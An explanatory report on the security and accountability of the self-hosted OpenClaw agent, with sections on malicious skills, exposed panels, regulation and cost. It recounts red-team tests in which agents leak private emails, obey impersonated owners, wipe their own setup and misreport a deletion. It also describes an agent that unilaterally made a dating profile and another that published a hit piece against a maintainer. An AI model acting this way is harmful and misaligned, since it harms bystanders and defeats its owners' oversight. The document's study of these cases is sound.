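Later researchers found much lower rates of malicious skills. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) and *MalSkills* (2026) each searched a very large collection of agent skills and confirmed which ones were malicious. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), by Koc, Rivera and colleagues at the OpenClaw Foundation and the chipmaker NVIDIA, published the verdicts of ClawHub's own automated review as of 31 May.

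| Source | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, by 16 February | over 10,700 | 824 | about 8% |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| *MalSkills* | about 150,000 | 400 | 0.27% |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | 206 | 0.31% |

The table doesn't show that ClawHub became forty times safer between February and May. Koi gave ClawHub its list of malicious skills so that it could take them down, and many were probably gone by May. Koi also counted every copy of an attack that one group uploaded under hundreds of names.

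Koc and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a measure of how common malicious skills are, because a language model gave the verdicts. The review also marked 25,504 skills (37.8%) as suspicious, which meant only that someone should look at them before trusting them. One was a television remote control by a known OpenClaw maintainer, who had not properly disclosed that other programs could send it commands. Three scanners fed into the review, and 81.9% of the skills they flagged were flagged by only one of them. An ordinary user who checks a skill with a single scanner could therefore easily miss a problem.

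### Installations exposed to the internet

O'Reilly also showed that he could reach some people's agents through control panels they had left open to the internet. From there an attacker could read the owner's messages and use every service connected to the agent. Several companies tried to count these panels and got very different numbers.

Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* found 21,639 web pages with the control panel's title on 31 January. Most required a secret token before showing anything, so an exposed panel was not necessarily open to everyone. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, counted more than 30,000 between 27 January and 8 February for the security company Bitsight. Constantinescu (2026), in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*, reports SecurityScorecard's count of over 135,000, far above other figures from the same day.

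In late March, Etay Maor of Cato Networks looked up the number during an interview and found almost 500,000, according to Claw Times. *ASTELD* (2026), a study that classifies autonomous agents, repeats a similar figure. It adds that researchers had seen material security risks in more than 30,000 installations, and that attackers could have used known flaws to take over more than 15,000.

But CyberDesserts (2026), in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*, reports only 63,070 exposed OpenClaw machines on 31 March, counting those that answered Censys's probes that day. Maor's total, also based on Censys data, was eight times as large, so it probably included many duplicates and entries that were no longer live. The lower figure is better evidence because its method is clearer. CyberDesserts also found that exposure had fallen sharply since February, and thought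 the publicity and repeated warnings had helped.

Whether the software or its users are to blame for these exposed panels depends on OpenClaw's default network setting, which is disputed. According to Techzine, SecurityScorecard said that OpenClaw accepted connections from the whole internet unless the user changed a setting. Censys and Steinberger say that it accepted only local connections by default. The default may have varied with the version or installation method. Techzine also reports that most of the installations SecurityScorecard found were running old versions, although a corrected version had been available since 29 January.

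### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* is the most detailed study of how OpenClaw agents treat the people around them. In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues set up six agents, each on its own virtual machine, with email accounts and access to Discord, a group-chat service. Four used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave. Of the sixteen published cases, ten are failures by the agents, five are attacks that did not work as planned, and one is a successful collaboration between two agents.

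In the first case, a researcher emailed a made-up password to Ash, an agent she did not own, and asked it to keep the password secret. She then asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it wiped its own email set-up after she had approved the plan twice. It reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. Ash could not use its email account again until its owner reinstalled the software.

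Other cases exposed private information. A researcher who pretended to have an urgent problem got Ash to send him a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the full text of nine. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to reveal a Social Security number from an email when a researcher asked for it directly. When he asked for the whole email, Jarvis sent it, including the number, a bank account and medical details.

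Ash could also mistake a stranger for its owner. When a researcher changed his Discord name to the owner's in a channel where they had already talked, Ash compared the account numbers and refused. He then opened a new private channel under the same false name, and this time Ash obeyed, deleting the files that held its memory and instructions and giving him administrative access. In a test after the two weeks, a researcher impersonated the owner again and told Ash that an invented man was planning violence. Ash emailed the accusation to everyone on its contact list.

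One agent's answers about the jailed Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai stopped partway through with only an "unknown error". Moonshot, the model's Chinese developer, had cut them off, and the harness played no part. The harness was public and the model was open-weight, but the agent's requests went through Moonshot's servers.

Some attacks failed. An agent recognised malicious instructions hidden in encoded text and in an image, and refused more than 14 variations of a trick that used false authority tags. Ash refused to forge the sender of an email, even after the researcher insisted it was a harmless exercise.

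Shapira and colleagues had given their agents unrestricted use of the command line and let several people talk to them, which OpenClaw's security advice warns against. Steinberger objects to demonstrations that ignore this advice and argues that researchers should state their settings, which Shapira and colleagues did. They wanted to show which failures were possible, so they did not estimate how often these happen. The study is therefore good evidence of what an agent can do in a group chat, but weak evidence about a cautious person's private assistant. The most serious failures involved agents running Kimi K2.5. A stronger model might have avoided some of them, just as GPT-5.5 stopped most of the attacks that Pirch and colleagues tried on OpenClaw.

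The agents were also less independent than the publicity about OpenClaw suggested. They rarely used the half-hourly calls or scheduled tasks to pursue a goal and usually asked their owners for detailed instructions.

### Moltbook and an unrequested dating profile

In the last week of January 2026, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a discussion site where AI agents post and people are only supposed to read. Most of its agents ran on OpenClaw. Some posts about consciousness or secret languages alarmed readers, but journalists found that people had written or directed many of the most popular posts. Moltbook is therefore poor evidence of what agents do on their own.

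Moltbook is better evidence about security. Every post is text from a stranger, and an agent that reads the site may also have access to its owner's email. Schlicht had an AI assistant write all the site's code. Researchers at the security company Wiz found a key in the site's public pages that gave access to 1.5 million agents' login tokens, 35,000 email addresses and private messages. Moltbook was able to fix the flaw within hours of their warning because it ran the only copy of the site. Meta bought Moltbook in March.

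Jack Luo, a computer science student, connected his OpenClaw agent to Moltbook and similar services to see what it could do. In February he discovered that it had made him a profile on MoltMatch, an experimental dating site for agents, and was screening possible partners. He had not told it to do this, and he said the profile did not reflect who he was. The news agency AFP examined other popular profiles on the site and found one that used photographs of a Malaysian model without her consent. It is unclear whether a person or an agent chose them.

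Luo had asked the agent in general terms to explore, and had given it the means to sign up for things. Nobody attacked it, and no code failed. The people it was screening also had reason to believe that Luo was interested in them.

### Who was harmed, and why

The record includes real crimes, accidents and staged attacks. This table sorts the kinds of harm by who bears them and what causes them.

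| Harm | Who bears it | Main causes | Would it occur in a closed product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills that steal passwords and money | The owner | A registry open to anyone; users who trust download counts or follow false installation steps | Yes, if the product accepts outside add-ons, though the company can check them first |
| Control panels that strangers can reach | The owner, and contacts whose messages the agent can read | Poor defaults or careless set-up; missed updates | Rarely, because the company runs the servers, but one mistake there can expose every customer |
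| Private messages sent to an outsider | The owner and contacts | Broad permissions | Yes |
| Unwanted profiles, false accusations | The owner, contacts and strangers | Broad permissions; vague or malicious instructions | Yes |

People affected by someone else's agent have the least protection, since they never chose to use it and cannot change its settings. They include the volunteers who received floods of automated bug reports and a maintainer of the Matplotlib software library, whom an OpenClaw agent attacked in a public post after he rejected its code.

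Most of these harms stem partly from broad permissions, which closed agents also have. Willison lists successful data-theft attacks on ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack, Microsoft Copilot and many other commercial products. The companies promptly fixed almost all of the vulnerabilities, usually by blocking the route the attackers used to get the data out. They could do this for all their customers at once, but no company could do the same for people who had connected their own tools to their own copies of OpenClaw.

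Publishing the code therefore contributed most to the harm by leaving each user to install and repair the software. Many users were not equipped to do this, and one maintainer publicly warned people who could not use a command line to avoid OpenClaw. Poor defaults made the harm worse. Even version 2.0, which made installation easier in August, left the sandbox off unless users enabled it.

Weaknesses in public code also spread to other products. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* notes that companies often base their private agents on open projects like OpenClaw or copy those projects directly. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) tried 205 attacks on one variant, QClaw, and 113 succeeded, including 85.7% of the attempts to obtain passwords and keys. A customer of such a product might not know that it shares OpenClaw's design.

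On the other hand, O'Reilly could send Steinberger corrections along with his criticisms because the code was public. He told 404 Media that Steinberger responded immediately and started publishing fixes. A closed registry also doesn't necessarily have fewer malicious skills than ClawHub. *MalSkills* found malicious skills in all seven registries it covered, including 262 in three registries that had security checks.

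### How common was harm?

The share of OpenClaw's users who came to harm is unknown because nobody knows how many users there were. The 247,000 stars are weak evidence of use. Scans miss everyone who kept the control panel private, as the developers advised, and may count a person with several machines more than once. The number of agents is even less useful, since Wiz found that Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents belonged to 17,000 people, an average of 88 each.

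The number of victims is just as uncertain. Koi counted malicious skills but did not report how many people they harmed. A user whose passwords were stolen might not notice for months, or might never connect the theft with a skill. Newspapers covered Luo's story because it was strange, but did not cover agents that sorted mail without incident.

Criminals attacked OpenClaw's users within about three months of its release, and tens of thousands of people left their control panels visible online. We can't tell from this evidence whether the average user was worse off than someone with a closed assistant. The companies that supply the models could help answer this, since they receive the requests from most OpenClaw installations and could at least estimate how many people use it.

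## Who can stop a self-hosted agent, and who answers for it?

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent using the name MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, turned it down. The agent searched through his past contributions and published an article of about 1,100 words attacking him. According to The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected*, the agent accused him of feeling threatened and wanting to protect his "little fiefdom".

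Shambaugh explains the refusal in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of blog posts from the same month. Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code contributions. He had also set this task aside for beginners, and had spent longer describing it than it would have taken him to do it. The maintainers later decided the improvement was too fragile to accept from anyone.

He estimated that a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, usually where people had followed a link straight to its article. The agent then posted an apology and went on submitting code to other projects. Nobody had identified the person running it, so outsiders didn't know whom to ask to switch it off, and the AI Incident Database's *MJ Rathbun* page lists the agent itself as the deployer.

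### What the operator admitted

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the article appeared and called the project a social experiment. Shambaugh reprinted much of the statement. The agent ran on a virtual machine with its own accounts, so it could not leak the operator's personal data. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did. The agent had instructions to find scientific software projects, fix bugs, submit the fixes and blog about its work, using timers to start each job.

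The operator's messages were mostly five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack on Shambaugh drew complaints, the operator told the agent to act more professionally and left it running.

Security guides recommend running an agent on a separate machine with separate accounts. Here, those precautions protected the operator from the agent, as intended, but they did not protect Shambaugh.

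The agent's personality came from a text file called SOUL.md. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and told it not to stand down when it was right, but contained no instruction to harm anyone and none of the usual tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. OpenClaw's default version of the file invites the agent to edit it. The operator claimed not to know when the line about not standing down had appeared.

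Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the article without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. His best evidence is the account's activity on GitHub. He found that the account worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours into that period. This makes a human impostor unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against the operator having directed the attack, because the log does not include the operator's private messages. The only description of those messages comes from an anonymous person with good reason to play them down.

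Shambaugh thinks it matters less than people suppose whether the operator ordered the attack or the agent acted unprompted, since easy automated harassment and an agent that attacks people on its own are both bad news. He is right as far as stopping the agent goes, because the operator could have done so in either case. The difference matters more for blame, since ordering an attack is worse than failing to supervise a program.

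### Five places to intervene

Apart from the operator, four kinds of company or site can interfere with a self-hosted agent.

| Who | What they can see | What they can do | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator | Everything, including files, messages and logs | Stop the program, cancel its passwords, require approval for each action | The operator isn't watching, doesn't care or wants the harm |
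| The site where the agent acts | Its posts and the details given at sign-up | Remove posts, suspend the account | The agent opens another account or publishes elsewhere |
| The model provider | Requests to its own models | Refuse a request, close the account | The requests look harmless, or the agent has another model |
| The server company | Payment details and network traffic, but not usually what the agent is doing | Shut down the machine | The agent runs at home, or the operator rents another server |
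| The code host | The published code and the public copies on its site | Remove the code | People already have copies |

The operator has by far the most control, but an agent like OpenClaw no longer needs the operator's attention to keep going. In its normal mode, Auto-GPT stopped when the user walked away, because it needed someone to type "y" to continue. MJ Rathbun's timers kept it running even when its operator neglected it.

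After the operator, GitHub was in the best position to stop the agent. The agent submitted its code, wrote its comments and published its blog through GitHub's command-line tool, so suspending one account would have interrupted most of its public activity. Willison (2026) noticed that the account's profile had a row of crustacean emoji, a common sign of an OpenClaw agent. But GitHub's terms of service allow automated accounts if a human sets up the account and accepts responsibility for what it does. Under those terms, someone was already responsible for MJ Rathbun, but a person can open an account with an email address that doesn't identify them, so Shambaugh had no way to find out who it was.

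He asked the operator to shut down the agent, and the account then became inactive. He also asked GitHub not to delete the account, because he wanted to preserve the public record. A site can meet both needs by freezing an account, which stops it from posting but still lets outsiders study what it did.

Shambaugh wants platforms to be required to enforce rules that identify agents, make their operators liable and let people trace an agent to its owner. Tracing would have helped him, but labelling would not, because MJ Rathbun openly identified itself as an OpenClaw agent. The problems with tracing are that many people have good reasons to use the internet anonymously and that a malicious operator can give false details. A site could reduce the first problem by keeping operators' verified contact details private and releasing them only under a court order.

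Server companies can't easily detect this kind of harm. An agent that writes articles produces about as much traffic as a person browsing the web, and far less than ARTEX. A server company would probably learn about an agent like MJ Rathbun only if a victim complained, and the victim would first have to find out which company was hosting the agent.

### Why deleting the code does not recall it

A programmer who copies a GitHub project normally gets all of its files and its history. The copy works without the original, and the author cannot find or disable it. If the author deletes a public project, the public copies on GitHub remain, and GitHub makes one of them the new parent of the rest. Agents already installed keep running, but deletion can make them less safe because it removes their usual source of security updates.

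Removing ARTEX from GitHub did not stop its spread. Anthropic had a stronger legal position when Claude Code's source leaked in March 2026, because it had never given the public permission to copy that code. TechCrunch reported that GitHub responded to Anthropic's copyright notice by disabling about 8,100 projects, including legitimate copies of material Anthropic had published itself. Anthropic said this was an accident and reduced its demand to one project and 96 copies. Copyright is also a weak remedy against rewritten versions such as Claw Code, because it protects a program's text much better than its ideas.

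Someone who publishes an agent under the MIT licence can't use even this remedy, because the licence gives everyone permission to copy. GitHub can still remove code under its own rules, which forbid using the site to deliver malware or run attacks. But those rules allow security tools that have both good and bad uses, so a penetration-testing agent can stay online until people start misusing it, when copies already exist.

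### Can a model provider halt an agent?

In the 2023 debate, OpenAI seemed able to stop Auto-GPT by closing accounts, unless the agent got another API key or broke into OpenAI.

A model provider can stop a self-hosted agent by disabling the model it relies on. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so in June 2026 it disabled both models for all its customers worldwide. Any agent that could call only those models would have stopped working, wherever it ran and whoever controlled the computer.

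This blunt measure also stopped harmless agents. To stop a single agent, a provider has to notice what the agent is doing and identify its account. Even then, blocking the account works only if the agent has no other model to switch to.

MJ Rathbun met none of these conditions. Most of its requests would have looked like ordinary programming, and even the request behind the attack was for a blog post about a public figure in a small community. Its operator rotated between providers, so a ban from one would have done little to disrupt the agent. In spring 2023 GPT-4 had few rivals, so an Auto-GPT user banned by OpenAI would have had to switch to a much weaker model. In 2026 a user can often replace the model by changing a setting.

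Providers could partly make up for this by warning one another about operators they have banned. They would need a reliable way to recognise a banned operator under a new name without sharing customers' private data. Even a perfect system among closed providers would not affect people who use open-weight models.

### How far behind are the open-weight models?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each open-weight model, he took its score on a general index and found the first publicly available closed model that had scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

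Kimi's lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It has grown by a day each day since, and will until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the real lag longer.

The delay seems to be longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, bases its estimate on a comparison of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, covers a newer model whose weights were not yet public when Barry wrote. On three simulated networks, Kimi performed about as well as a closed model that Anthropic had released in June, five months before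 Kimi's weights came out. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network. In July, the institute had estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, and it thinks the July figure still roughly holds.

A provider's power to cut off a newly dangerous ability therefore lasts about three to seven months. After that, someone can get a similar ability from a model that nobody can withdraw. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, treats this delay as useful because, if the closed models are safe and the open ones are not, people have about six months to prepare with help from the closed ones. That is plausible for software flaws, which defenders could find and repair in advance, but it depends on them using the time, and many small organisations take longer than six months to install an update.

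Downloading a model is also easier than running it. 问舟 (2026) reports in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家, that Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed, far too much for a single consumer graphics card. Most users will rent powerful servers or pay a company to run the model for them, and those companies can close accounts too. The off switch of 2023 still exists for the largest open models, but many competing companies now hold it, and a customer banned by one can go to another.

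Some models are small enough to run on a home computer, where no company could switch off the agent. Qwen3.8-27B, one of the models Liu and Han tested, has about a hundredth as many parameters as Kimi. With the same compression, it would take up roughly 14 gigabytes and fit on a good gaming computer.

The lag also doesn't protect against harm that older models can already do. Writing a nasty article about a programmer doesn't take a frontier model, so someone who wanted another agent like MJ Rathbun could run one at home today.

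### Are open weights the immediate problem?

On LessWrong, danielms (2026) argues in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* that the worry about open models is misplaced because the greatest danger is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems until humans can no longer contain them. According to the post, current open-weight models are not intelligent enough for this and can't work unaided for long enough, and smaller developers lack the huge computing power that AI research requires. The leading companies' private models are much further ahead, and the gap is probably widening. The post concludes that governments should stop frontier development, which doesn't require banning open-weight models. The writer discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models.

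That interest is a reason for care, but the argument about priorities is reasonable. If the most dangerous systems are the unreleased ones, restricting Kimi would not make them safer. Raschka's figures complicate the proposal. If the leading American companies stopped today and Moonshot didn't, Moonshot could match their public models within months and then become the frontier developer. A halt would have to apply to whoever is in front, including companies that publish their weights. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, so an American law alone could not impose such a halt.

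The argument danielms makes also concerns only one danger, loss of control. The ARTEX attackers, who favoured DeepSeek's open-weight models, harmed people without any self-improving AI. Even if danielms is right about loss of control, that doesn't settle who answers for an agent like MJ Rathbun.

### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face argued for limiting the agents themselves in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They ranked AI systems by how much control passes from people to the program. At the bottom, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Higher up, the model chooses which tools to use and whether to take another step. At the top, it writes and runs new code without human control.

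Mitchell and colleagues examined values including safety, privacy and accuracy, and concluded that the risks to people grow as users give up more control. In one of their examples, from 1980, American computers wrongly showed a large Soviet missile attack. People discovered the mistake by checking other systems, but a fully automatic system might have acted on the warning. The researchers supported partly autonomous agents that people can override.

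*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, another paper from the same year, by Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang, offers a partial reply. It treats autonomy as a design choice, separate from the agent's capability. Its five levels depend on the user's role, from an operator who directs every step to an observer who only watches. On this view, a developer can reduce the risk of a very capable agent without making it less capable, by requiring a person to approve important actions.

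The Matplotlib case fits this reply, because the same software would have been much less dangerous if it had saved the article as a draft and waited for approval. But when the code is public, anyone can change the level of autonomy the developer chose. Approval also helps only if the person giving it understands the plan. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher had twice approved the plan by which the agent Ash wiped its own email set-up.

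Mitchell and colleagues' limit would be almost impossible to enforce against hobbyists, who can easily write the loop themselves, but it could still influence what large projects release. A narrower default would keep automatic bug-fixing but require approval before an agent publishes anything about a named person, spends money or writes to a stranger. That default would have stopped MJ Rathbun's article unless the operator had deliberately turned it off, and an operator who had done so would have found it much harder to blame the agent.

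### The hobbyist who publishes the code

If a hobbyist in France publishes an agent's harness on GitHub, charges nothing and collects no data, three European laws might apply, but each places few, if any, obligations on the hobbyist.

The EU AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are supplied for a use the Act classes as high-risk, fall under its prohibitions, or are subject to its transparency rules, which cover, among others, systems that talk directly to people. An assistant like OpenClaw could easily fall under the transparency rules. However, the Act's duties mostly concern people who supply a system commercially or put it into service, so an unpaid author who only posts code probably has none. A company that gives away an agent to attract customers has a much weaker case for avoiding those duties.

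The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software sold in the EU. It does not apply to open-source software that its developers supply outside a commercial activity, or to volunteers who contribute code to somebody else's project. It sets lighter duties for an "open-source software steward", an organisation that gives lasting support to free software intended for commercial use. A steward must have a security policy, co-operate with the authorities and report certain flaws that attackers are exploiting, but authorities cannot fine it for breaking these rules. The OpenClaw Foundation may qualify as a steward. The reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and most of the others start in December 2027.

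The new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so a victim can claim compensation for a defect without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Member states have to write it into their own law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It excludes free software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds a hobbyist's code into a paid product, the company, not the hobbyist, is liable for defects in that code.

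Being unpaid therefore protects the hobbyist more than the licence does. The hobbyist can lose that protection by selling the program or supplying it in exchange for users' personal data, but accepting modest donations that only cover costs shouldn't affect it. National laws on negligence and crime still apply, and an open-source licence would not protect someone who advertised an agent as a way to break into banks.

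American state laws on frontier AI don't apply to the hobbyist either. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, cover developers that train models with enormous computing power. The main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Publishing a model's weights does not exempt a company from SB 53. But neither law regulates harnesses, and an incident like the one at Matplotlib, which involved no deaths, injuries or risk of catastrophe, is far less serious than those SB 53 requires developers to report.

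### The firm that hosts it

The law treats a firm that hosts an agent's code, as GitHub does, very differently from one that runs the agent for customers on its own servers.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a site does not become the supplier of open-source code merely by storing it in a public repository. The EU's Digital Services Act protects a hosting company from liability for illegal material that users upload, as long as the company doesn't know about it and removes it promptly once it does. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives websites broad protection from lawsuits over what other people post, and would probably have protected GitHub if Shambaugh had sued it over the article.

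A firm that sells access to a running agent has many more duties. Under the EU AI Act, it generally has to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, a rule that began to apply in August 2026. Because it supplies the agent commercially, it also can't rely on the Product Liability Directive's exclusion for unpaid software. If a defective agent destroyed a customer's family photographs, the customer could claim for the lost data.

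The directive covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data that people don't use for work. Purely financial losses and breaches of privacy are not grounds for a claim on their own. A person in Shambaugh's position could not use it to claim for a damaged reputation, even if a large company had sold the agent that wrote the article.

### The user who runs it

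The EU AI Act places duties on organisations and professionals who use AI systems, but not on individuals who use them for purely personal purposes. A European running MJ Rathbun as a private experiment could argue that they had no duties under the Act.

Older laws fill part of the gap. European data protection law has an exception for private household activities, but in the Lindqvist case of 2003 the EU's Court of Justice refused to apply it to a Swedish woman who had written about her fellow church volunteers on a public website. The exception would not cover an operator whose agent researches a named person and publishes the results publicly online either. Defamation law also applies to articles written with software, although a victim usually has to show that the operator was at fault.

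California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars people who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The claimant still has to prove their case, and the defendant can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. That would be a weak argument for MJ Rathbun's operator, who told the agent to answer critics by itself, gave it a place to publish and did not read what it wrote. The European Commission proposed a directive to make claims over harm caused by AI easier to prove but withdrew it in 2025, so fault in the EU is still mostly a matter for each country's courts.

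The operator is therefore the person most clearly responsible for a self-hosted agent and also the hardest to find. A victim in the United States can sue an unnamed defendant and ask a court to order GitHub or a model provider to hand over the account details. This takes time and money, and may produce only a disposable email address. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location but did not publish them because he didn't want to start a witch hunt.

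### China's limits on OpenClaw

In March 2026, the Chinese government warned government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, against installing OpenClaw on office computers, Bloomberg reported. Some had to report existing installations so that security staff could check and possibly remove them. The industry ministry also published advice for everyone else through its vulnerability database, such as using the latest official version, keeping the agent off the public internet and granting it as few permissions as possible.

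The restriction fell short of a national ban and left the code available. In the same month, local officials in Shenzhen's Longgang district proposed subsidies for businesses that build on OpenClaw. The two policies are compatible because a leak from a state bank could harm millions of people who never chose to use an agent, while a small software company mostly risks its own data and its customers'.

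The restrictions are easier to enforce than a rule against publishing or downloading because a state bank already controls its employees' computers and can check what they install. Private companies can do the same on their own networks. These restrictions would not have helped Shambaugh, because the agent that attacked him ran on a virtual machine its operator controlled.

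## Why can most people not use agent code that is free to download?

The person behind MJ Rathbun could set up a virtual machine, hold accounts with several model companies and use timers to start jobs, but few people outside software work could have done the same with OpenClaw, even though its code is free. Anyone who downloads it still has to install and maintain it, get access to a good enough model, pay for that model, and know how to run the agent safely. A free licence doesn't remove any of these barriers, but it does let other people build easier versions, including hosted ones.

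### Auto-GPT in 2023

Inquirer Technology's *AutoGPT* (2023) said that anyone could use the program for free but would need programming experience. Its ten-step instructions required readers to get an API key from OpenAI, open an account with Pinecone, and copy the code from GitHub. Readers then had to open a terminal, a window for typing commands, to find the project's folder and install the extra software it needed. Finally, they had to paste the key into a settings file and rename the file.

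Someone who managed all this could still lack access to a good model. OpenAI decided who could use GPT-4 through its API, so programming skill did not help. Many people did not yet have access and had to run Auto-GPT on the weaker GPT-3.5. Mowshowitz was one of them, and joked in *On AutoGPT* about "us clowns without proper access".

People who could not run the agent in April 2023 missed little. Mowshowitz found that it often got distracted or stuck in a loop, and that GPT-4 or Bing could already do most of what people reported as successes, such as market research. The barriers matter more now that agents are useful.

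### Installing OpenClaw and keeping it running

In January 2026 an OpenClaw maintainer known as Shadow warned on Discord that the software was "far too dangerous of a project for you to use safely" if you couldn't understand how to run a command line. Many people wanted to try it anyway. Kim (2026), who posted *famous Lobster, Openclaw* on a forum for Apple users, found the installation confusing and didn't know how to read what the terminal printed.

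To install OpenClaw the official way, the user only had to paste one line into the terminal, which downloaded and ran a script. Chua, a software engineer, praised the guided set-up that follows in *Who is OpenClaw for?* but called it the bare minimum. Afterwards the user has to keep a program running all day, look after API keys, connect messaging apps, adjust settings and check skills written by strangers before installing them. Chua considers this the work of someone who manages servers for a living. Engineers who can do it often have less need of OpenClaw, because they already use tools like Claude Code.

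The project's developers accepted part of this criticism. When they announced OpenClaw's Mac installer, they admitted that even technically experienced users had struggled with set-up for more than 30 minutes. They had released a Windows installer in June, and neither installer requires the terminal. Security Boulevard's *The ‘Absolute Nightmare’ in Your DMs* (2026) reports that Tencent Cloud, DigitalOcean and Alibaba Cloud also offered one-click installation on their servers.

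Installation is therefore a much smaller barrier than it was in January. Maintenance is harder to simplify, because somebody has to notice when an update fails or a key stops working, and many early users left old versions running.

### Getting a model and paying for it

An OpenClaw user in 2026 can choose from many good models, but the terms of access still matter. Chua wrote that Anthropic was banning people who ran OpenClaw on a flat-rate Claude subscription, which left them paying per token through the API. According to OpenClaw's *Get started*, the guided set-up can now reuse some subscriptions, as well as API keys and models on the user's own computer. A local model has no per-token charge, but it needs a powerful computer and usually makes a weaker agent.

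OpenClaw can also cost money when nobody is using it. Its half-hourly check sends the user's memory files to the model even if there is nothing to do.

Suppose the agent makes 48 of these checks a day, with one model call each, and the user also gives it ten jobs that take ten calls each. Each call sends 20,000 tokens and gets 500 back. The 20,000 is slightly more than Claude Code sends in instructions and tool descriptions with each step. The assumed prices are round numbers rather than any company's list prices: $0.30 per million input tokens and $1 per million output tokens for a cheap model, and $5 and $25 for a top one.

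| Use over 30 days | Calls | Cheap model | Top model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-hourly checks | 1,440 | $9 | $162 |
| Jobs the user requests | 3,000 | $20 | $338 |
| Total | 4,440 | $29 | $500 |

Almost all of the bill is for input. With this pattern of use, each extra dollar in the price of a million input tokens adds about $89 a month, so readers can estimate the bill using a real price. Many companies charge less for text that repeats from one call to the next, which could reduce the bill considerably. A check that finds something to do would increase the bill because it would take several calls.

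Chua also repeats rumours of people spending $500 to $2,000 a day. On the assumptions above, $500 would pay for about 4,400 calls to the top model, or three a minute for 24 hours. A bill that large would require very heavy use, much longer prompts or an agent stuck in a loop, so it is a poor guide to what an ordinary user would pay.

Even $29 a month is more than many people will spend on an experiment. The cheap model may also be less safe, as Pirch and colleagues' attacks on OpenClaw suggested, so a user who saves money on the model may need to know more about security.

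Cost is a common complaint even among people who get OpenClaw running. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to find 73,093 first-person accounts of using OpenClaw, or trying to, in Reddit posts from 31 January to 26 April. The model labelled what each writer cared about and whether they got it. Writers who cared mainly about the agent working on its own were satisfied in 77% of posts, compared with 43% for those who cared mainly about fair access. In posts about how the agent tracks and limits its costs, 35% of writers were satisfied, the lowest rate for any of the 18 aspects studied. These percentages cover only people who posted on Reddit, and leave out anyone who gave up without saying so.

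### Knowing how to run it safely

The first three barriers stop people from using an agent, but the fourth usually doesn't, because an agent with dangerous settings works as well as one with safe settings until something goes wrong.

NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent* strongly recommends running OpenClaw on a separate computer or virtual machine, giving it its own accounts, and never exposing its control panel to the internet without a login. This is good advice, but a beginner may not know what a virtual machine is. Separate accounts also make the assistant less useful.

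*Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) cites a 1999 study by Whitten and Tygar to argue that security settings designed by experts consistently fail people without technical knowledge. The paper proposes turning expert advice into plain instructions. These would help users with the settings, but users would still have to judge whether a particular skill or email was trustworthy.

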